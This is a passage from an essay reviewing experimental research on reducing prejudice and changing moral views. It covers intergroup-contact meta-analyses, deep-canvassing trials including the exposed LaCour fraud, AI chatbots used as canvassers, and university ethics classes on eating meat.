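Reviewers who combine these experiments all find that contact reduces prejudice on average, but they disagree about how much. The table compares two recent reviews with *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, which Paluck, Green and Green published in 2019. "Bundled" means participants received something else along with contact, such as job training, and the researchers compared them with people who received neither.

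| Review | Experiments | Average effect | Preregistered experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27, in person | 0.39 SD | 0.02 SD (3 experiments) |
| Clochard | 61, in person | 0.29 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Lowe, contact alone | 25, in person or online | 0.08 SD | All preregistered |
| Lowe, bundled | 22, in person or online | 0.13 SD | All preregistered |

(Some of Lowe's 41 experiments allow both comparisons, so they appear in both of his rows.)

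One reason for the gap is publication bias, which affects small experiments most. Paluck, Green and Green estimated how the reported effect depends on an experiment's standard error, which is larger when the experiment is less precise:

expected effect = −0.014 + 2.09 × (standard error)

A small experiment with a standard error of 0.3 would report an effect of about 0.61 SD, a large one with a standard error of 0.05 would report about 0.09 SD, and an infinitely large one would report almost no effect. But the confidence interval for that last estimate runs from −0.46 to 0.43, so the pattern is a reason for suspicion and does not prove that the true effect is zero.

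Reviewers also choose which results to count. Mousa measured six kinds of behaviour and three attitudes. A reviewer who counted only weekly training would record a far larger effect than one who averaged all nine. Paluck, Green and Green used the outcome that each paper emphasised, while Lowe used every outcome that the researchers had named in advance as primary. Lowe also compared his method with Clochard's on 13 experiments that appeared both in his review and in an earlier version of Clochard's. Their average effect was 0.12 SD by Clochard's method and 0.04 SD by Lowe's. The difference comes from the choice of results and comparisons within those experiments.

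The reviews also cover different people. In the 2019 review, contact had especially large effects on prejudice against people with disabilities, and without those studies the average effect falls from 0.39 to 0.20 SD. Only three of the 41 experiments Lowe reviewed were in the 2019 review. In about half of the 41, the participants' average age was above 25. Clochard found somewhat smaller effects in that age group than among students and children.

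Clochard argues that contact works even after allowing for bias. A correction for unpublished results lowers his average to 0.24 SD, and a correction for researchers' selective choice of analyses lowers it to 0.17 SD, both clearly above zero. But these corrections depend on assumptions about how the bias arose, while preregistration prevents much of it. Lowe's figures are therefore the better guide to what a new programme would achieve. They may still be slightly too high, because he could find results for only 41 of the 53 experiments that met his criteria.

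### From the people met to their group

Allport's theory is about prejudice towards a whole group, so contact has to improve attitudes towards more than the people met. The 2006 meta-analysis concluded that it does. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the group in general were 0.14 to 0.20 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. This difference is larger than the average effect of contact. Clochard also found a slightly larger effect on views of the people met, though his average for the whole group was still positive. Lowe's estimate is more relevant because it compares outcomes within experiments, but few experiments measured both kinds of outcome.

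Limited generalisation can be quite reasonable, because one person reveals little about a large group. Suppose that you rate people's friendliness out of 100, and that members of an outgroup vary around their average with an SD of 20. You think you know this average to within about 5 points (also an SD). If you meet *n* members who are on average 20 points friendlier than you expected, the usual formula for combining new evidence with an earlier belief says that you should raise your estimate of the group's average by

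20 × 5²*n* / (5²*n* + 20²)

Meeting one such person should raise it by 1.2 points, and meeting six should raise it by 5.5. If you meet the same person six times, you learn more about that person but hardly anything more about the group. In half of Lowe's 41 experiments, participants met only one member of the outgroup.

Chakraborty, Lowe and colleagues tested this idea in India by assigning Hindus to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with the same person did more to create social and economic ties. Only those who worked with several people changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, as the formula would predict, but neither group changed its behaviour towards Muslims in general.

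People may also treat a likeable member of an outgroup as an exception. Some psychologists think the effects of contact generalise better to the whole group when people are reminded of each other's group and see the person they meet as typical of it. Others think such reminders maintain the division. Modern experimenters often avoid drawing attention to groups so that participants will not guess the purpose of the study. If the first view is right, this could make generalisation less likely.

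Relationships may last longer than changes in attitude. The Iraqi footballers were still training together after six months, and in an Indian youth camp run by Ghosh, Lowe and two colleagues, the increase in friendships between Hindus and Muslims had not faded after a year. The Norwegian men's more egalitarian attitudes did not last six months. These are only three cases, and Clochard found no general tendency for effects to fade. He warns, though, that researchers may be more likely to run long follow-ups when the first results are good.

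Contact can also affect people who did not take part. *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (Grady, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in 15 Nigerian communities where farmers and herders were fighting over land. Ten randomly chosen communities took part in an 18-month programme, and the other five received no programme. In the programme, mixed committees spent $27,000 on local projects such as boreholes, residents discussed the conflict in public meetings, and community leaders received help with mediation.

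Lowe reports that attitudes between the groups improved in the communities with the programme, people felt safer, and more herders visited the farmers' markets. Most residents had not been directly involved, so the researchers think that norms had changed across the community. This is plausible, but the experiment compared only 15 communities, and its effects could have come from the mediation or the money as well as from contact.

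### Testing Allport's conditions

Lowe found that the 14 in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions had slightly smaller effects than the rest, although they should have had larger ones if Allport was right. Those that also involved long contact had an average effect of about 0.05 SD. In Hungary, for example, researchers randomly assigned seats to more than two thousand schoolchildren, who then sat next to a classmate of another ethnicity for several hundred hours. The researchers detected no effect on discrimination or friendship.

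Clochard had online participants judge from 0 to 100 how far each experiment met each condition. Surprisingly, experiments with higher scores for common goals had smaller effects, by about 0.07 or 0.08 SD for every ten points. Clochard treats this relationship as descriptive, and the experiments also differed in their participants, activities and outcomes, any of which could explain it. All of them scored between 43 and 86 for common goals, so they provide little evidence about contact without a common goal.

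Comparing different kinds of contact within one experiment gives better evidence. In the cricket leagues, Lowe randomised opponents as well as teammates. Playing with men from other castes improved behaviour between castes, while playing against them seemed to worsen it, though that estimate was imprecise. Common goals therefore appear to help. Lowe also paid some teams for their joint performance and paid players on other teams for their own, which gave those teammates a reason to compete with one another. Mixed-caste teams had similar effects under both pay schemes.

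In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Some teams worked on assembly lines, which required constant coordination, and others did jobs that required little. Mixing reduced productivity on the assembly lines but not in the other jobs. However, it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes to Muslims only on the assembly lines, so the need to cooperate seems to have made contact more effective.

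An experiment in Mexico by Greene and colleagues tested whether equal status matters when supporters of opposing parties meet. Pairs worked together online for ten minutes on trivia questions and a short discussion. The researchers told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards a reward, and others that only one partner's answers would count. Both kinds of contact immediately made people more tolerant of the other party's supporters, but only the effect of equal contact lasted.

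These experiments provide more support than the comparisons across studies for the idea that common goals, cooperation and equal status make contact more effective. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a condition can improve the effect of contact in a particular setting without making that effect large. For example, two weeks of pleasant cooperation might change attitudes more than two weeks of unpleasant cooperation and still change them very little.

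### Online contact

Online experiments in Lowe's review had effects about 0.25 SD larger than in-person ones, even after he allowed for the length of contact and the timing of the follow-up. In a typical online experiment, Rossiter and Carlson paired American Democrats and Republicans to chat about the 2020 election, while people in a control group wrote essays about it on their own. Three days later, those who had chatted were 0.36 SD less hostile to the other party than the control group.

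Lowe suggests three possible explanations. People may be less anxious when they do not meet face to face. Online experiments may be better run, with participants paying closer attention to the conversation and the questions. Or participants may more easily guess the purpose of an online study and give the answers they think the researchers want.

Another possibility is that hostility between political parties is easier to change than other kinds of prejudice. Six of the seven online experiments concerned political opponents. The other, on religion, also found a strong positive effect, but one experiment is too little evidence to conclude that the group involved makes no difference. Six of the seven also used only text messages. Researchers could test whether the medium matters by randomly assigning similar pairs to meet online or in person.

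### When contact makes relations worse

The average effect is 0.08 SD, but some programmes may do harm. Lowe estimates that the true effects of contact vary between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 SD. If they follow a bell curve, about 21% are below zero, because zero is 0.8 of these standard deviations below the average. Allowing for uncertainty in both the average and the spread, Lowe expects about a quarter of future programmes to have negative effects, including programmes that meet Allport's conditions. His 95% range for the effect of a new programme is about −0.2 to 0.35 SD.

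Clochard describes backlash as rare because only 8 of the 209 effects in his review were significantly negative. The two findings are compatible, because a programme that makes prejudice worse by 0.05 SD will seldom produce a statistically significant result. Most of the harmful programmes would therefore appear to have no effect.

Mousa and colleagues randomly assigned Lebanese and Syrian adolescents to single-nationality classes or mixed classes, where the two groups cooperated, in a 12-week support programme. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice than the others but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The difference in attendance came mainly from the Lebanese, the dominant group. The researchers suggest that the adolescents may have had enough contact for the time being.

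The Indian youth camp experiment compared boys on teams that were half Hindu and half Muslim with boys on teams of eight Hindus and two Muslims. More contact made boys 0.22 SD less willing to play with a stranger from the other religion, and this effect was mainly among Hindus. Yet the camp as a whole improved relations between the groups, by 0.15 SD among Hindus and 0.10 SD among Muslims, compared with boys who did not attend. A mixed programme can therefore improve relations even when adding more members of the outgroup does not. Lectures promoting an inclusive Indian identity seem to have contributed to the camp's effect.

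### Groups that researchers have hardly studied

Allport's theory grew out of relations between Black and White Americans, but none of the 41 experiments in Lowe's review studied race relations. Older experiments did, mostly with students. Paluck, Green and Green found no experiment on racial or ethnic contact whose participants were over 25. Many later trials have included people over that age, but mainly to study other divisions, such as caste, religion and nationality.

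Clochard found no in-person experiments in Latin America, and only two each on prejudice based on age, disability and gender. Researchers also know less about minorities' views than about majorities'. When an experiment reported results for each group separately, Paluck, Green and Green used only the majority's. Mousa left Muslim players out of her main analysis because all of them were on mixed teams, so she had no comparison group for them.

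There is little experimental evidence on contact with gay people either, even though contact is a popular explanation for the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Only three of Clochard's 61 experiments concerned LGBTQ people, and two of them tested doorstep conversations, which some reviewers count as contact. In the third, Dessel brought heterosexual teachers from an evangelical Christian community in the United States together with gay, lesbian and bisexual volunteers for nine hours of discussion over two months. Experimenters cannot randomly assign who has a gay son or who learns that an old friend is gay, so the kind of contact that Lee and Mutz linked to large changes of opinion remains almost untested.

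## Deep canvassing: experiments with doorstep conversations

Researchers can randomly assign visits from a canvasser, which they cannot do with friendships. In deep canvassing, a canvasser talks with a stranger for about ten minutes or more, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories with them. The canvasser often does not belong to the group under discussion.

### What happens on the doorstep

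In 2015, staff and volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center and the South Florida organisation SAVE went door to door in Miami. The county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and the campaigners feared a backlash.

Canvassers knocked unannounced, asked for a particular voter and introduced themselves as volunteers from SAVE. They said there might be a vote on repealing the law, asked what the voter thought of it and why, and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They also explained what "transgender" means, and those who were transgender said so.

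Next, the canvasser asked about a time when other people had judged the voter negatively for being different, and encouraged the voter to relate that experience to what transgender people go through. Psychologists call this analogic perspective-taking, because the voter tries to understand someone else's situation through a similar one of their own. At the end, the canvasser asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and how.

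Canvassers do not criticise hostile remarks. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, explain that people resist persuasion partly because giving way means admitting a mistake, which is harder to do in front of a canvasser who seems to disapprove of them. Arguments also invite replies. Someone who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs, but a story about what happened to a particular person is harder to argue with.

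### The fabricated study of 2014

The first famous study of deep canvassing was a fraud. In December 2014, *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at UCLA, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. They reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer towards gay people, and that the effect lasted for over a year.

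David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. LaCour and Green had reported that over 12% of the voters they invited agreed to take their survey. Broockman and Kalla got a notably lower response rate in their own pilot, so they called the firm they believed had run the original survey. The firm had never heard of the project or the employee they asked for.

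In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) showed that the first round of answers in LaCour's data, supposedly from Los Angeles County, was statistically indistinguishable from a national survey carried out in 2012. The later rounds looked like the first with random noise added, and the answers changed far too little between rounds. In one of the two supposed experiments, the statistics they reported imply a correlation of about 0.96 between people's first and second ratings of their warmth towards gay people. Real people are far less consistent on such scales. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same moral dilemmas a week apart, the correlation was 0.66.

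Green had never checked the original survey records. He asked *Science* to retract the paper, and it did. The retraction notice, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, cited false statements about funding and payments to participants. LaCour published a 23-page defence. *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes Green as saying that "fabricated data were grafted onto an existing dataset". The retraction left the method untested, and Broockman and Kalla later tested it.

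### The Miami experiment

Broockman and Kalla reported the first real trial in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They wrote to 68,378 registered voters in Miami, inviting them to take what looked like a general university opinion survey, and 1,825 completed it. They randomly assigned 913 of these voters to a conversation about transgender people and 912 to a conversation about recycling, keeping members of each household in the same group. When the 56 canvassers, 15 of whom were transgender, visited, 501 of the voters came to the door.

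Broockman and Kalla surveyed the voters again three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. Each survey included dozens of questions on other subjects so that voters would not connect it with the visit, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had. Of the 501 voters, 385 took the last survey.

Voters who had talked about transgender people were more accepting of them in all four surveys. The conversations raised voters' warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The conversations worked on both Democrats and Republicans, and on voters who were initially more hostile than average as well as those who were less hostile. Canvassers who were not transgender were effective too.

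Support for the anti-discrimination law is closer to a moral attitude, but the results on it were less clear. In the first two surveys, the conversation made no difference to support for the law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question and registered this change before the six-week survey. In that survey, voters who had talked about transgender people were 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a seven-point scale.

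In the same survey, everyone watched one of three real advertisements from campaigns against similar laws elsewhere. Support fell in both groups immediately afterwards, but a gap of 0.40 points remained between them. By three months the effect of the advertisement had worn off, and the gap was 0.30 points.

These last two results are fragile because they are significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which assumes that the conversation could not have reduced support. Changing the question was sensible, but it meant that only two of the four surveys provide evidence on the law.

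### Why canvassers talked about recycling

The conversation about recycling served as a placebo. People who come to the door for a stranger may differ from people who do not, for example by being older or more sociable. If Broockman and Kalla had left the comparison group alone, they would not have known which of its voters would have come to the door. They could not fairly have compared that whole group with only the voters in the treatment group who answered.

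Without the placebo, Broockman and Kalla could still have compared the two full groups of about 900, but most people in the treatment group never had a conversation. The effect on those who came to the door was 0.16 SD. Since only 27% of the voters did, the average effect across everyone assigned would be about 0.04 SD (0.16 × 0.27). To detect this smaller effect equally reliably, they would have needed about 3.6 times as many survey respondents. With the placebo, they could compare people who had answered the door for one conversation with people who had answered it for the other.

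Among people who stayed at the door long enough to give their opinion of the law, the estimated effect was 0.22 SD. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, the conversations would therefore add about 2 percentage points of support among all the voters canvassers tried to reach, 8 points among those who answered the door, and 11 points among those who began the conversation. A campaign deciding how many doors to knock on needs the 2-point figure, while the 11-point figure is the best guide to how much a conversation changes the people who have one.

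The placebo lets researchers identify the people who would open the door, but a brief chat about recycling does not reproduce the experience of a long, friendly conversation. To find out which part of the conversation matters, researchers have to compare different versions of it.

### With and without the stories

Kalla and Broockman tested deep canvassing in three further experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. The partner organisations had no experience with it.

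The first experiment concerned unauthorised immigrants and took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. Canvassers told voters a story about an immigrant they knew or, if they were immigrants, about themselves. They also asked voters for a story about a time when someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it. They then corrected common misconceptions and gave reasons for supporting immigrants. A second group of voters had the same conversation without the stories, and a third had a placebo conversation.

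The second experiment concerned transgender people. In one version, canvassers exchanged personal stories with voters and showed a video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet and other customers stepped in. In the other version, canvassers showed and discussed the video without exchanging stories. The third experiment used personal stories over the phone.

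The table gives the average effects across all the follow-up surveys, on an index that combines prejudice and views on policy.

| Conversation | Subject | Effect on all who identified themselves | Effect on those who began talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | Transgender people | 0.16 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Personal stories and arguments | Unauthorised immigrants | 0.08 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Arguments without stories | Unauthorised immigrants | 0.02 SD | 0.03 SD |
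| Personal stories and video | Transgender people | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Video story only | Transgender people | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Personal stories by phone | Transgender people | 0.04 SD | 0.08 SD |

The effect of arguments without stories was indistinguishable from zero. This helps to rule out that voters were only trying to please somebody, because they could tell equally well from either version what the canvasser wanted. The difference in length probably doesn't explain the result either. Conversations with stories lasted 11 minutes and those without lasted 5, but in the second experiment the longer version had no clear advantage over the shorter one.

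The effects on views about immigration lasted until the final survey, an average of four and a half months after the conversations, although by then the effect on prejudice alone was no longer statistically significant. Views on policy changed at least as much as prejudice did, unlike in the Norwegian army experiment on ethnicity. Voters in the placebo group strongly supported an average of 29% of the policies in the survey, such as legal status for people brought to the country illegally as children, compared with 33% for voters who had the conversation with stories. The share of policies that voters supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, so some of the change came from existing supporters becoming firmer.

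All the later effects were at most half the size of the Miami one. Kalla and Broockman think this is mainly because the Miami campaigners had far more practice. Before the second and third experiments, the two researchers had predicted that conditions would be less favourable. The Miami estimate may also have been too high by chance, as first results from small trials often are.

### What makes the conversation work

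*Listen for a change?* tested whether being listened to makes people more open to persuasion, as campaigners have long believed. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and both effects were still present five weeks later. Non-judgmental listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the subject, but it did not make them any more likely to change their views.

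This is strong evidence that listening is not what makes deep canvassing work, at least for people who have already agreed to a conversation. Listening might still matter on a doorstep, where an annoyed voter can end the conversation before the story begins.

Reasoning by analogy also seems unnecessary. In the second of the three experiments, voters who only watched and discussed the video changed about as much as those who also talked about being treated differently themselves, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) followed this up with three field studies and a survey experiment. It separated analogic perspective-taking from two other techniques, one in which the voter conveys the perspective of someone in the outgroup and one, called perspective-getting, in which the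 voter hears about it. Conversations that used only perspective-getting reduced prejudice and opposition to inclusive policies as much as conversations that used all three.

The best-supported ingredient of deep canvassing is therefore hearing a story about what a member of the group has been through. How the story affects listeners is less clear. These experiments show that canvassers don't need to ask people to imagine themselves in the other person's place, but people may do so unprompted, and Haidt's model allows for views to change this way. A story also contains information, and it may make listeners angry on the person's behalf or remind them of a value they already hold.

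Kalla and Broockman found that perspective-getting affected several of these possible mechanisms. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses their study as an example of why tests of mechanisms are hard to interpret. If a story makes people both more empathetic and less prejudiced, the empathy may have reduced the prejudice, or the story may have changed each separately. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities without further assumptions.

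### Does it matter who knocks?

Deep canvassing does not require meeting a member of the outgroup, because in the immigration experiment canvassers who were not immigrants clearly changed people's views. Their estimated effect was 0.08 SD, compared with 0.12 SD for immigrants. Immigrants should do better if deep canvassing works as a brief form of contact, but this difference could easily be chance.

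Campaigners also wonder whether to match canvassers to voters by demographic characteristics. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, combined eight experiments with 6,139 participants. Six were canvassing trials about transgender people, immigration or abortion, and two were video calls between ordinary Democrats and Republicans. The pairings were random or nearly random, so voters who got a canvasser like themselves should otherwise resemble those who did not.

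In the six canvassing trials, sharing a race with the voter added just 0.007 SD to an average effect of about 0.10 SD, although 80% of a small group of academics and campaigners had expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. The 95% confidence interval reaches 0.06 SD, so matching by race could still make a conversation noticeably more effective, but Broockman and colleagues calculate that the gain would need to be about 0.10 SD to justify the cost. Sharing a gender or being within 15 years of the same age did not reliably help either. Only 5% of conversations matched on race, gender and age together, too few to say much about the combined effect.

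### Where the method is weak

The effects do not always last. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025), in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, ran a preregistered trial, again with a placebo, of conversations in favour of policies to put fewer people in jail. Half of the conversations explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal legal system, and half did not mention race. Both versions increased support for the policies a week later. The effects were much weaker after people had seen an opposing message, and also after six months.

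This differs from the trials on transgender people, where opposing advertisements made little difference. Kalla and Broockman also mention an earlier canvassing experiment on abortion in which the stories failed to persuade. On both jail and abortion, opponents can tell powerful stories of their own, such as a crime victim's. That may partly explain the difference, though these trials did not test it.

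All of these canvassing campaigns tried to move opinion in a liberal direction, so they don't show what would happen if both sides used the method at once. Kalla and Broockman suggest that the effects on policy views might cancel out, but that people might still become more tolerant of those who disagree with them.

Even small lasting effects are unusual in political campaigning. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and estimated that contact from campaigns has, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose. However, campaigns could persuade some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable people. Contact long before election day also had an immediate effect, but it tended to fade.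 Comparing deep canvassing with these results makes it look somewhat more effective than it should, because party loyalty affects people's choice of candidate but may not affect their answers to a survey question about immigrants in the same way.

Deep canvassing is also slow. In the immigration experiment, canvassers reached about 30% of the voters on their list, and support for the average policy rose by 2.2 percentage points among those they reached. At that rate, a campaign would have to try to reach about 150 voters and talk to about 45 of them to gain one net supporter of a typical policy. At 11 minutes each, those conversations would take more than eight hours, not counting training, travel or unanswered doors. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the 2.2-point estimate falls just short of statistical significance.

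The people in these trials are also a select group. Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 voters to the first survey for the immigration experiment. Of these, 7,870 took part, canvassers reached 2,374, and 1,384 answered the final survey. Those who remained were slightly older, whiter and more politically active than the voters invited. Weighting the results to correct for these differences usually made the estimated effects a little larger. But weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, and people who answer long surveys and talk to canvassers may be unusually open to persuasion.

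The main results also come from survey answers. If effects on behaviour are smaller than effects on survey answers by as much as Lowe found for contact, almost 0.1 SD, most of the effects in the later trials would disappear. Kalla and Broockman call for tests of whether these conversations change how people vote or treat others. Kalla told Retraction Watch that he and Broockman had carried out "at least nine or ten replications in various forms", which makes a fluke unlikely, but independent teams have run far fewer tests.

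### Automated canvassers

Software could make such conversations much cheaper. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an automated agent on social media an adapted version of the scripts that transgender allies had used in the original study. The agent detected the topics people raised and replied with relevant prewritten messages, including information and stories about other people's experiences. It also encouraged people to consider a transgender person's point of view.

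After statistical adjustments, people who had talked to the agent were more accepting of transgender people. But the two groups dropped out at different rates, which can create a false effect. Suppose 95 of 100 people in the comparison group finish the study, but only 80 of 100 in the treatment group do. If the 15 extra people who left were the most hostile, the remaining treatment group would seem more tolerant even though nobody had changed. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore calculated how large or small the effect could be under different assumptions about the missing people, and the range included zero.

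In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with a large language model about either immigration or smartphones. Immediately afterwards, the immigration conversation had reduced prejudice by 0.12 SD and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14 SD. These effects were similar to those of human canvassers on people who began talking with them. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment, reported in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had an AI match its case for transgender rights to each person's moral values. Much of the initial effect was gone after a week.

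An AI has no immigrant friends or memories of its own to talk about, but this may not matter much, since a stranger's story on video also worked on the doorstep. When Costello and colleagues analysed the transcripts, they found that people had changed most in conversations where the AI asked about their experience with immigrants, they said they had none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of information alone did not predict change. This agrees with the human trials, but Costello and colleagues did not randomly assign who heard a story, and people who say they know no immigrants may have had more room to change.

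## Moral arguments: experiments in classrooms, laboratories and online

In the deep-canvassing trials, doorstep conversations that gave voters reasons to support immigrants but left out the personal stories had almost no effect. Those conversations lasted about five minutes. A philosophy class gives an argument a better chance, because students read it in full and then spend most of an hour looking for flaws.

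### A philosophy class on eating meat

James Rachels, an American philosopher, wrote a ten-page article called "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason.
2. Modern meat production causes animals a great deal of pain.
3. Enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for causing that much pain.
4. So it is wrong to eat meat produced in this way.

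The second premise is a factual claim and the other two are moral ones. Many people accept the first premise but have never applied it to what they eat.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested the argument on 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read Rachels on eating meat and discussed his argument for 50 minutes in a small group. The rest did the same with an article by Peter Singer, one of the three researchers, which argues that people should give money to effective charities instead of spending it on luxuries. Students who read Rachels also got a link to an optional 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, and a third of them said they had watched all of it.

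Two of the researchers, Singer and Cokelet, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had previously found that ethics professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but reported eating it about as often.

About a week after the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. On the full seven-point scale the difference was 0.35 SD, about three times the effect that Kalla and Broockman's most effective conversation about immigration had on voters who began talking. The comparison somewhat favors the class, since the researchers had chosen meat partly because they thought students' opinions on it were unstable, and they measured those opinions only once.

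The questionnaire was anonymous and the charity group did not take up Singer's conclusion, which makes it less likely that students simply wrote what they thought their teachers wanted to read. Students in the charity group were no more likely than those in the meat group to call spending large sums on luxuries unethical, and they were 0.25 SD less inclined to say they planned to avoid it. The argument about meat persuaded students, while the argument about charity, taught in the same way to the same kind of student, may have backfired.

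The researchers later obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold meant to leave out small snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found only one student who had bought meat before the class and clearly bought none afterwards, so the fall came from many students cutting back a little rather than from some becoming vegetarian. The fall showed no sign of fading over the several weeks that the records covered.

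There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the researchers did not know they would get the card records, so they could not preregister the analysis. They did preregister another measure of eating, a $10 restaurant voucher. In each group, 10% of the students who used it bought something vegetarian, but only a third of all the students used it, so this test could have missed a difference of several points. Second, assignment to groups was only close to random for most students in the spring, and it was more haphazard in the autumn.

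### The film, the teacher and the facts

All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and many students had seen at least part of the film. Either could have caused the result. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore ran a second study, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), with 730 students who all read Rachels and discussed his argument. About half of the groups watched the film first. In the others, the assistants tried to keep the discussion unemotional. This time most of the assistants were not vegetarians.

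Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% in the film groups and from 37% to 56% in the groups without the film. At the end of the class the assistants left the room, and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In the film groups 36% did so, and in the others 41%. Vivid footage was therefore unnecessary for changing what students said. (Every student took the class, so the rise in agreement has no comparison group of its own, but the first experiment makes the class the likeliest cause.)

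The table shows, for both studies, the share of card purchases that contained meat. The second study's comparison group was students not taking the courses.

| Group | All purchases, before → after | $4.99 or more, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat class | 28.1% → 24.8% | 51.6% → 45.3% |
| First study, charity class | 27.9% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 51.9% |
| Second study, class with film | 29.6% → 20.9% | 51.4% → 36.7% |
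| Second study, class without film | 29.8% → 25.1% | 50.0% → 46.8% |
| Second study, no class | 30.7% → 30.4% | 52.0% → 53.0% |

Only 113 students in the second study used their cards. The fall among those who had not seen the film was barely significant for all purchases and not significant for the larger ones. The film groups cut back about 4 points more, but the 95% interval for that difference is roughly −2.5 to 10.5 points, so the film may have added a lot or nothing. However, the analysis was preregistered and the overall fall was similar to that in the first study, which makes it much harder to dismiss the first result as a product of flexible analysis.

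The teaching assistant's own diet made little difference to purchases. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among students with vegetarian assistants and from 28% to 23% among the rest. Students whose assistant said he or she was vegetarian ended up agreeing with Rachels more than students whose assistant said he or she ate meat, by 0.32 standard deviations, but the second group had also moved towards his view. Other differences between assistants may matter more. In the first experiment, agreement ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's, a wider range than chance would explain.

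Classmates probably influenced each other's decisions too. The share of students who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One assistant told the researchers that before she could leave the room, a student had stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

Neither study separates the effect of argument from the effect of information. Rachels's article both describes how farms treat animals and draws a moral conclusion, and everyone in the meat groups was assigned all of it. A student who already accepted the first and third premises might have changed her mind only because she learned something about pigs. That would be an effect of information, though the information could only change her view because she reasoned from it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that read the facts without the argument.

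It is also unclear whether students ate less meat because they had changed their opinions. In the first study, students' agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated only weakly (−0.13) with the share of their later purchases that contained meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may already have disapproved of factory farming and only then decided to act on it, while others may simply have found ham less appealing.

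### Lectures, pamphlets and documentaries

Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas-Bustamante (2017), in *Environmental Awareness and Consumer Behavior*, registered a similar trial at Occidental College in Los Angeles. They randomly assigned whole classes to hear either a talk of about 50 minutes on meat and climate change or one on another topic, and tracked the students' cafeteria purchases. The climate talk also covered the health benefits of eating less meat, so it was only partly a moral argument.

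Reports differ on how long the effect lasted. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' meals, then gradually returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year. *Eating to Save the Planet*, the Vegan Society's summary of the first-year results, reports a fall of 4.6 percentage points that was still statistically significant over the full year. A later analysis of more than 100,000 meals, *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), found a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal.

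The later analysis has the most data, but more meals cannot make up for a small number of classes, and the first-year results came from ten classes. Before the talk, students in the comparison classes were already buying more meat (about 65% of meals, against 58% in the other classes), so the two groups were rather different by chance. Three years is a remarkably long time for the effect of a single lecture to last, and the finding needs to be replicated with many more classes.

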